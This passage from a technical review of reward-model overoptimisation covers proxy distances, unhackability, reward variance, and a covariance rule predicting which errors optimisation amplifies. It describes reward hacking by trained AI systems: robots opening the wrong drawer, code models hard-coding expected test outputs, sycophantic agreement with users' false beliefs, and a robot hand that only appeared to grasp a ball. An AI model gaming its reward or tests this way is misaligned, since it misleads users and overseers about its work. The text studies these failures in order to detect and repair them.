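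STARC's regret bounds cover any pair of policies, not only the best ones. Suppose $\pi_2$ scores at least as well as $\pi_1$ on the proxy. The upper bound is

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R,\hat R).$$

The lower bound is that, for some such pair, the loss is at least $L$ times the same product. $U$ and $L$ are positive constants that do not depend on the two rewards.

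Q is an example of why the choice of policies matters. Crossing once and then staying in room 2 scores 5 on Q and 13 on the target. A policy that crosses from room 1 with a probability of 59% at each step, and always returns immediately, scores 5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second leaves the Q score unchanged but loses 8 of a possible 13 target points, more than the 5.7 lost by optimising Q completely.

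A small STARC distance rules out large losses of this kind. A large one means some pair of policies has a large loss, though an optimiser might never encounter that pair. The theorems prove that $U$ and $L$ exist in each environment, but not that they are close together. Any other distance with both kinds of bound agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

EPIC has no lower bound of this kind. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also criticise its upper bound for depending on the size of the rewards rather than the range of total reward that policies can achieve. Adding 1,000 to every target reward in the two-room example doesn't change any decisions and leaves the range at 13, but it makes EPIC's bound almost 200 times larger.

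This disagreement is partly about purpose. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that remains valid when the environment changes, and noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If actions have no effect, for example, regret is zero whatever the proxy. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment. Computing STARC therefore requires at least samples of how that environment responds to actions, and the samples must come from wherever the policy will be used.

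Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance described above. Estimates from samples were less reliable in a continuous robot-arm task. The estimated distance was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the target, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for the target's negative. The estimates ranked the proxies correctly, but the regret bound is of little use with an error that large. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes another distance, with its own regret bound, for when the available samples cover few of the possible moves.

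All these distances require scores from the target or from a stand-in. When neither is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between proxies built by different methods and trusting the largest cluster. However, proxies that share an error, like the reward models Eisenstein and colleagues trained, would also cluster.

### Why exact safety is nearly unattainable

A stricter approach requires the proxy to be unhackable, meaning that raising its score can never lower the target score. Skalse and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point on the target. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned.

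This safety is lost if the robot can act randomly. Suppose it can also clean the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise do nothing, which scores 0.9 on both the proxy and the target. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the target, so switching from the kitchen to the attic raises the proxy score from 0 to 0.9 but lowers the target score from 1 to 0.9.

If a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. A 60% mixture follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst one otherwise. If another policy matched the 60% mixture on the target but only the 40% mixture on the proxy, it would be better than the 50% mixture on the target and worse on the proxy, so the proxy would be hackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture on both rewards, so the proxy and the target rank all policies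 identically.

Apart from constant rewards, the only unhackable proxies are those at a STARC distance of zero from the target. This holds even among policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues proved that a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, but a language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so its set of possible policies is not finite.

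They describe their definition as arguably too strict. It counts reversals of any size, including those between policies that no optimiser would reach, so a proxy that counts as hackable may never cause trouble. They suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some tolerance. A small STARC distance gives such a guarantee because it limits how large a reversal can be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the repaired proxies avoid reward hacking as defined less strictly by Laidlaw and colleagues.

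### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Developers of language models rarely calculate these distances. They usually rely on ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that a reward model gets right. Ranking accuracy requires only preference labels, but it does not measure how far apart the scores are.

A proxy with perfect accuracy can still be hackable. Suppose three answers have target scores of 0, 1 and 10, and proxy scores of 0, 9 and 10. The proxy ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a proxy score of 9 and a target score of 1, while one that gives the best or worst answer with equal probability averages 5 on both. The proxy and target therefore rank these two policies in opposite orders.

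Accuracy also doesn't show how quickly a policy will learn. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers to a prompt. Policy-gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning used on language models, makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's average. If all the likely answers score about the same, the policy changes slowly. The team proved that the time needed to raise the target score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. In a simplified setting, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

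In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy using an open reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth from the gold model by compressing the differences between its scores without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured the following, shown here for three of the trained proxies:

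| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 0% policy's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold model itself. After one epoch, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of reward variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models,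 one of which the team had designed to be accurate but slow.

This advantage of high variance applies to short training runs. With longer training on a proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models generally reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no single reward model is best for every policy. In a separate experiment with public reward models, the model that raised the gold score the most varied from policy to policy.

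### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the result

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark of the same name. For most of its prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They then used each model to choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on this best-of-16 task.

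The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts, some of which had top benchmark scores but hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

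Other studies also found that benchmark scores were poor predictors. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out a judgement and have similar accuracy on several benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy earned steadily more reward during training with either model. With one, the policy kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following, but with the other, its average score collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than its score on the original RewardBench. Responses tended to get longer in training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

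A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict downstream results somewhat better, though still weakly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

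Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain part of the problem by showing that some errors help training. In one of their examples, the best answer has a target score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more common than the best one, training on the target first makes the mediocre answer dominant. Progress then stalls because the policy rarely produces anything else. With a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy reaches the best answer sooner. Yet this error lowers the proxy's ranking accuracy and would also increase its reward distance from the target.

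They therefore tested a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's current average, since training will usually make such answers less likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used ArmoRM as the gold model. The new measure usually predicted the increase in gold score better than ordinary accuracy. But the rank correlations were below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and some were negative.

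## Predicting which errors optimisation will amplify

Ranking accuracy and reward distances each reduce a proxy's errors to one number, but optimisation makes some errors more common and removes others. A simple rule predicts which errors will become more common, using only outputs sampled from the reference policy.

### The covariance rule

The rule follows from the reweighting formula, which multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{\beta \hat r(y)}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy score and a higher β means more optimisation pressure. Sort the outputs into outcomes, such as success and several kinds of failure. Outcome $c$ then has the share

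$$p_\beta(c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\mathbf{1}_c\, e^{\beta \hat r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\beta \hat r}]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_c$ is 1 for outputs with that outcome and 0 for the rest. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{dp_\beta(c)}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(\mathbf{1}_c, \hat r) = p_\beta(c)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\beta[\hat r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_\beta[\hat r]\bigr).$$

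An outcome becomes more common as long as its average proxy score is above the average for the policy's current outputs. Under weak optimisation pressure, these outputs are still close to the reference policy's, so samples from the reference policy are enough to predict whether an outcome will become more or less common.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts, handles the wrong object in 15% and achieves nothing in the other 65%. With invented proxy scores, the shares change like this:

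| Outcome | Proxy score | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 5.3 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.80 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 86% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.75 | 15% | 27% | 35% | 14% |
| Other failure | 0.10 | 65% | 32% | 5% | 0% |

The average score starts at 0.34 and wrong-object failures score 0.75, so their share grows along with that of successes, at the expense of the other failures. The share of wrong-object failures peaks at β = 5.3, when the average reaches 0.75, and returns to its original level only at about β = 29. The success rate rises throughout, so a target score that counts only successes doesn't reveal the increase in wrong-object failures. This proxy also scores every success above every failure, so its accuracy in ranking successes against failures is perfect.

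Biologists use the same relation to describe natural selection. As *The Price equation program* (2018) states it, selection changes a trait's average by the trait's covariance with fitness. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived similar dynamics for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. In their model, the share of wrong answers falls whenever the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. They trained a language model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted. However, their model gives every wrong answer the same chance of being accepted. In the robot example, the overall failure rate falls from 80% to 60% at β = 2, while wrong-object failures nearly double.

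### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in robots trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Their main proxy was Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from an instruction and eight camera frames. As a stand-in for the target, they used the simulator's record of how far each drawer had moved, which Robometer does not receive. They counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. They counted it as a wrong-object failure if the attempt fell short of that and the robot pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further.

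The reference policy had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. The table gives the average changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
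| Simulator's record of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margin of error for wrong-object failures is just under 4 points, so the small rise in the last row could be due to chance. After three more runs with Robometer and three with the simulator's record, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 points higher with Robometer (p = 0.0002). The two groups of policies ended at similar KL divergences from the reference policy, about 2.5 and 2.3 nats per decision, so a difference in optimisation pressure doesn't explain the result.

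Robometer's scores explain why optimisation amplified wrong-object failures. On the reference policy's attempts, it gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Most failures made little progress and scored far lower. In a second set of runs, which started from a different policy and used a different drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared each test attempt before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways before training became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

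Stopping earlier would only have reduced both the gain in success and the rise in wrong-object failures. In the second set of runs, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points at the first checkpoint and by 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at the next three. Success also rose at every checkpoint, so the target score had no peak at which to stop.

Luo and colleagues also tested the policies from the first set on a physical robot arm, without further training. They ran 120 trials of the reference policy and 120 for each reward, divided among three trained policies. The reference policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record. The difference in wrong-drawer rates between the two rewards was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The success rate rose from 10.8%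 for the reference policy to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's record.

### Why the proxy looked accurate

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Robometer reached 0.850 on the reference policy's attempts, but 0.539 when the only failures counted were wrong-object failures.

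The overall figure is a weighted average. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$A_{\text{overall}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}.$$

Only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong object, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer's accuracy against the other failures was 0.914, so its overall accuracy was 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, overall accuracy would still have been 0.76.

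To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every kind of attempt scored below 0.02. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that had opened the top one by mistake averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores therefore reflected the kind of task the instruction described, but not which drawer it named.

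This weakness may not appear in every test, because how often a reward model makes a particular error depends on what the policy does. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, reported 18 true positives and no false positives in its own reinforcement-learning test.

The decomposition exposes errors that an overall figure hides, but accuracy on the difficult pair doesn't predict how much more common the failure will become under optimisation. Predicting this requires comparing the failure's score with the average score for all attempts. In five smaller drawer experiments, the difference between these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-object failures, while accuracy on the pair had a correlation of 0.10.

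### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues had already seen the Robometer drawer results when they applied the rule to them. For a stricter test, they made their predictions in advance for a task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby.

The reference policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so training could make it stack the decoy more often only by making it stack the target less often. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target, not the overall average. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube was in the second position.

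| Layout | Prediction | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No rise | 18% | 0% |

Each result comes from three training runs. In the flagged layout, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Training on the simulator's success signal in the same layout removed the decoy stacks, so the rise in decoy stacks came from training on Robometer's scores.

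The last layout is the most informative. In attempts with the near-red decoy, the cubes were placed as in the flagged layout, so applying the rule to those attempts alone would predict that decoy stacks become more common relative to target stacks. But the policy had learned a single position bias that applied with both decoys. Blue decoy stacks in the second position scored only 0.17, and Robometer's average score across both colours was higher for the target's position. Training removed the decoy stacks for both colours, as the pooled calculation had predicted.

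In the middle layout, decoy stacks scored about 0.52 against an overall average of 0.34, so comparing them with that average would have given a false alarm. Using the rule therefore requires knowing which outcomes the policy can exchange for one another.

Across nine studies of the two tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the simulator's signal. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. Each prediction required between 120 and 512 attempts by the reference policy, while one training run required 5,040 attempts.

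The sizes of the changes were harder to predict. Luo and colleagues reweighted the reference policy's drawer attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, close to the measured 10.0 and 10.2. They also tried a classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels, which scored wrong-object failures below average. Reweighting predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 16. As predicted, wrong-object failures did not increase.

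Stronger optimisation can turn the same error into ordinary overoptimisation. In some of the smaller experiments, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen network, and training concentrated its choices on the highest-scoring inputs. In one of these runs, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Wrong-object failures scored highest in that run, so under strong optimisation they replaced successes as well as other failures.

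### Removing the reward for the wrong object

The rule also suggests a repair, lowering the harmful outcome's score until it no longer exceeds the scores of the outcomes it can replace. Luo and colleagues did this by changing the images. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored an image in which the upper drawer had never moved. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

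Training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same changes as training on the simulator's record produced. In the flagged stacking layout, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, since the stacking runs still ended with 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced drawer successes from 88 to 25 of 512. The reference policy had nudged another drawer slightly in nearly all its successes, so the rule withheld reward from those too.

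The repair requires a simulator and a list of the objects that should not matter, but no outcome labels. It works because Luo and colleagues already knew what the error was. It doesn't transfer directly to essays, which have no equivalent of an unnamed drawer that engineers can put back.

### Sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) had earlier used the covariance rule to explain why language models trained on human preferences often agree with a user's false beliefs. If each answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, weak optimisation increases agreement when agreeing answers have the higher average score. The rate of change is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average scores, where $p$ is the share of agreeing answers. With a difference of 0.5, agreement initially grows by 12.5 percentage points per unit of β if the reference policy agrees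 half the time, but by about 0.5 points if it agrees 1% of the time.

To measure the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers, the team used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers of each kind, then scored all 128 with open reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then ran best-of-n sampling without those instructions. The share of agreeing answers rose with n on the prompts where they had scored higher on average, and fell on the others.

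Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content. Some of the measured difference could therefore reflect a preference for encouraging or confident language.

They trace the difference to the labellers' preferences, not to a mistake in how the reward model learned them. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the difference in average scores equals the average log-odds that a labeller prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one. That average can be negative even when labellers usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation reduces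 agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the trained policy, measured by KL divergence, that stops an error from becoming more frequent. The change is equivalent to subtracting a constant from the proxy score of every output that contains the error. In the invented robot example at β = 2, subtracting 0.38 keeps wrong-object failures at 15%, and success reaches 47% instead of 40%. Applying this to sycophancy requires a detector that recognises agreement with false beliefs during training, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The team did not test the correction in training.

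### Limits of predicting from initial samples

All these predictions require someone to sort the reference policy's outputs by outcome first. If Luo and colleagues had recorded only success and failure, their samples would have shown successes scoring above average and failures below, but would not have revealed the problem with the upper drawer. The labeller must also be able to recognise the error.

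The error must also appear in the sample. An outcome that occurs once in 500 attempts has about a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 512. If the reference policy never produces an outcome, reweighting cannot create it, and Rad and colleagues' model has the same restriction. But real training can produce new behaviour. Luo and colleagues describe their rule as only a first approximation when training changes the whole network.

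Average scores can also give the wrong prediction under strong optimisation, because exponential weighting increasingly favours the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If 1% of the corrections score 3, agreement has a much higher average score and at first becomes more common as β increases. Above a β of about 2.2, the rare high-scoring corrections carry so much weight that agreement is less common than under the reference policy.

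The training procedure also affects how soon an error takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems whose automatic tests had known loopholes, and measured the first step at which at least half of a policy's answers exploited a loophole. Some policies reached that point later than others that had exploited loopholes less often before training. The same starting policy could also reach it at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. Sampling more answers could make a policy reach it sooner, probably because rare exploits were then more likely to appear and be reinforced.

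In one set of problems, the policy could earn full reward by passing only the tests shown in the prompt. At first, most of the answers that did so were ordinary incorrect programs, and far fewer had the expected outputs written directly into the code. Both kinds earned the same reward, so the covariance rule predicts that they grow in the same proportion, but the hard-coded programs came to dominate. A likely reason is that hard-coding carries over from one problem to another, whereas an ordinary mistake tends to be specific to its problem.

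Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that learns from real training runs how reinforcing an answer to one problem changes the answers to others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to make predictions for eight new training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. It predicted the median time at which exploits became dominant with an average error of 11.3%. This method can account for effects that the covariance rule leaves out, but it requires several complete training runs on the same problems and a detector that already recognises the exploit.

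## Whether results with a stand-in hold for the real target

In the robot experiments, a simulator recorded exactly how far each drawer had moved. No instrument records what a person would approve of on reflection, so many of the measured curves for language models come from gold models instead. Applying those curves to people requires an inference. Optimising a proxy for the gold model eventually lowered the gold score, so optimising a proxy for human judgement should eventually lower the quality people care about, at roughly the same optimisation pressure. The inference depends on four premises:

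- A proxy trained on a gold model's labels errs about the gold model in the same way as a proxy trained on human labels errs about people.
- The proxy and the gold model do not share errors.
- The gold model remains reliable on heavily optimised outputs.
- The labels express what people want.

### The gap that the experiment leaves out

Gao and colleagues drew ordinary training and the gold-model experiment side by side, with human labellers at the start of one diagram and the gold model at the start of the other. After that point the diagrams are the same. The difference is clearer if the chains start further back, because the gold model itself learned from human choices:

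| Set-up | Steps from the target to the policy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | What people want → human choices → proxy → policy |
| Gold-model experiment | What people want → human choices → gold model → gold model's choices → proxy → policy |

Errors can enter at every arrow, but the experiment detects only those that enter after the gold model.

For a single output with target score $T$, gold score $G$ and proxy score $P$, all on the same scale, the proxy's total error has two parts:

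$$P - T = (P - G) + (G - T).$$

Suppose an answer deserves a score of 0.5 but gets 2.0 from the proxy and 1.2 from the gold model. The experiment records an error of 0.8 and misses the other 0.7. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a flawed evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the gold model also scores them the same, the experiment measures no error in a proxy with the same flaw.

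Experiments with a gold model more closely resemble ordinary training when an AI judge supplies the preference labels, as in some current systems. In both cases, the labels come from a model, and the proxy can diverge from that model in the same way. But the judge still differs from people. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots, and that repeatedly training policies and evaluators together can make them converge on shared blind spots. An experiment with a fixed gold model can't reproduce that convergence.

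### Errors that both models share

Suppose networks of a certain family tend to overrate long answers, whatever labels they learn from. A proxy trained on human labels will then score long answers higher than people would, and the error shows up when people judge the optimised answers. In a gold-model experiment, the gold model overrates long answers too, so its labels favour them and the proxy's bias counts as accuracy.

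The table shows invented gains over the reference policy at two levels of optimisation. Here the proxy and the gold model give the same undeserved bonus for length:

| | Light optimisation | Heavy optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Length bonus in both models | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Error in the proxy alone | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gold score | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Proxy score | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Measured gap (proxy minus gold) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
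| True gap (proxy minus target) | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Under heavy optimisation, the measured gap is less than a third of the true one. The gold score also rises from 1.5 to 2.4 while the target score falls from 1.0 to 0.4, so experimenters would find no overoptimisation.

A preference for long answers is a realistic example of a bias that a stand-in and its proxies could share. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. They did not measure how much their gold model shared this preference with the proxies, but they warned that correlated reward models might keep the results from transferring.

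Shared errors also help defend the experiments. If the gold score falls even though the proxy and the gold model are so alike, a proxy for human judgement should do at least as badly, because a network has less in common with a person than with another network. For this reason, Gao and colleagues later described their measurements as a lower bound on overoptimisation. The argument is persuasive as long as the shared errors inflate both scores, as the length bonus does.

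A gold model that gives a lower bound on the damage is much less help for comparing remedies, because it may exaggerate their benefit. Suppose a new training method removes all the error found only in the proxy but leaves the length bonus, which the gold model shares. Under heavy optimisation, the measured gap falls from 0.8 to 0, and the method seems to have solved the problem, but the true gap falls only from 2.8 to 2.0. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, trained on human preferences, had this weakness because their members often made the same mistakes.

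### Labels from people and labels from a network

People often disagree about which answer is better, so their labels lack the consistency of a gold model that always picks the higher-scoring answer. On a subset of the summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

These figures give a rough estimate of label noise. Suppose every pair contains one better summary, and each person independently picks it with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 73% implies that $p$ is about 0.84, so about 16% of labels would be wrong. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of their gold labels to imitate human disagreement. By the same formula, two labellers with that error rate would agree only 62.5% of the time, so the flipped labels probably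 contained more random noise than human labels of this kind.

However, people sometimes disagree because they want different things, not because one of them has made a mistake. One person may prefer a shorter summary and another may want more detail. No single score can match both people's choices, however much data the proxy is trained on. A gold model's choices all come from a single score, so adding random errors to them does not reproduce this kind of disagreement.

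Proxies for human judgement seem to improve with more data and larger models, as proxies for a gold model do. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. With 6.7 billion parameters and all the data, the reward model approached the accuracy of a single person. But these accuracies were measured before optimisation, so they do not show that the peak moves as it does with a gold model.

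Gao and colleagues also saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT, a system that answers questions with the help of a web browser. This is a reason to expect such curves on other tasks, but it is little evidence about whether they would appear with human judges.

### Scores for heavily optimised outputs

Within the experiment, the gold score is correct by definition. To represent human judgement, it must also be correct about outputs unlike the gold model's training data, and heavy optimisation produces many of these. If the gold model overrates strange answers, the measured gap will be too small. If it underrates unusual but good answers, the measured gap will be too large, and the gold score could even fall when human judges would see no decline. The measured gap is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the gap between the proxy and human judgement.

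Some evidence suggests that reward models remain reliable on unfamiliar material. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When labellers improved a summary with small edits, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

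These results suggest that a reward model can respond to meaning as well as style. But nobody had searched for changes that would fool the model. An optimiser searching for high scores may find outputs that fool the proxy, and some of these may also fool a gold model from the same family.

A measure can also become less accurate as the outputs improve. ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people. On summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The probability the imitation models gave a summary also became useless as a guide, while the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

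Exploitation can't explain the drop for ROUGE, because the policy had not been trained on it. The better policy's summaries may instead have been closer in quality and so harder to rank. Whatever the cause, a stand-in that works on the reference policy's outputs can stop working on those of an improved policy. Researchers can detect this only by collecting new human judgements.

### What people found when they judged the outputs

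The most direct way to test whether results with a gold model hold for the real target is to replace the gold model with people. Stiennon and colleagues did this in their early experiment on overoptimisation, where people both supplied the labels and judged the optimised summaries. Human preference still rose and then fell across the policies, one of which reached a KL divergence of about 250.

This is good evidence that the rise and fall is not an artefact of using gold models. People did the scoring in this experiment, so a bias shared by all reward models could not have hidden the proxy's errors. The central finding of the 2022 experiments had therefore already appeared with human scorers.

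The same experiment can't confirm the formulas, though. It used one early version of the reward model, so it doesn't show how the curve changes with the proxy's size. It also measured how often people preferred a policy's summary to one written by a person. That share must be between 0% and 100%, but a gold score is unbounded, so the constants from one kind of curve don't apply to the other.

Stiennon and colleagues also used human judges to compare proxies of different quality. When they optimised summaries by best-of-n, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower rate with ROUGE than with any of their reward models. Weaker proxies generally peaked earlier and lower in the gold-model experiments too, but the match is only partial because ROUGE is a fixed formula, not a learned proxy.

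Later work has mostly tested the curves on newer systems without returning to human judges. In 2026, Yang, Mahmoud, Raychev, Aouad and their colleagues all scored their policies with other models. Their results make it less likely that overoptimisation was specific to GPT-3, but they still depend on how closely those models' scores match human judgements.

### Approval without correctness

Human judgements can also be stand-ins for the real target. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters wanted it to grasp the ball but rewarded it for appearing to. A proxy that predicted their choices perfectly would also have rewarded the appearance of a grasp, and so would a gold model trained on those choices.

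Supervising labellers better can close part of this gap. In an earlier summarisation project, labellers rated the summaries highly but researchers considered them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. The 77% agreement between labellers and researchers came after these changes. Labellers can therefore learn to apply researchers' standards, which is useful when those standards are the target.

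It can be unclear which preferences count as errors. The policies trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the baselines. After the team controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones fell by about 5%, though it was still about 65% for the larger policy. Some of the extra approval may have come from a bias towards length, or people may have valued the extra information. An experiment that treats people's choices as the truth can't distinguish these explanations.

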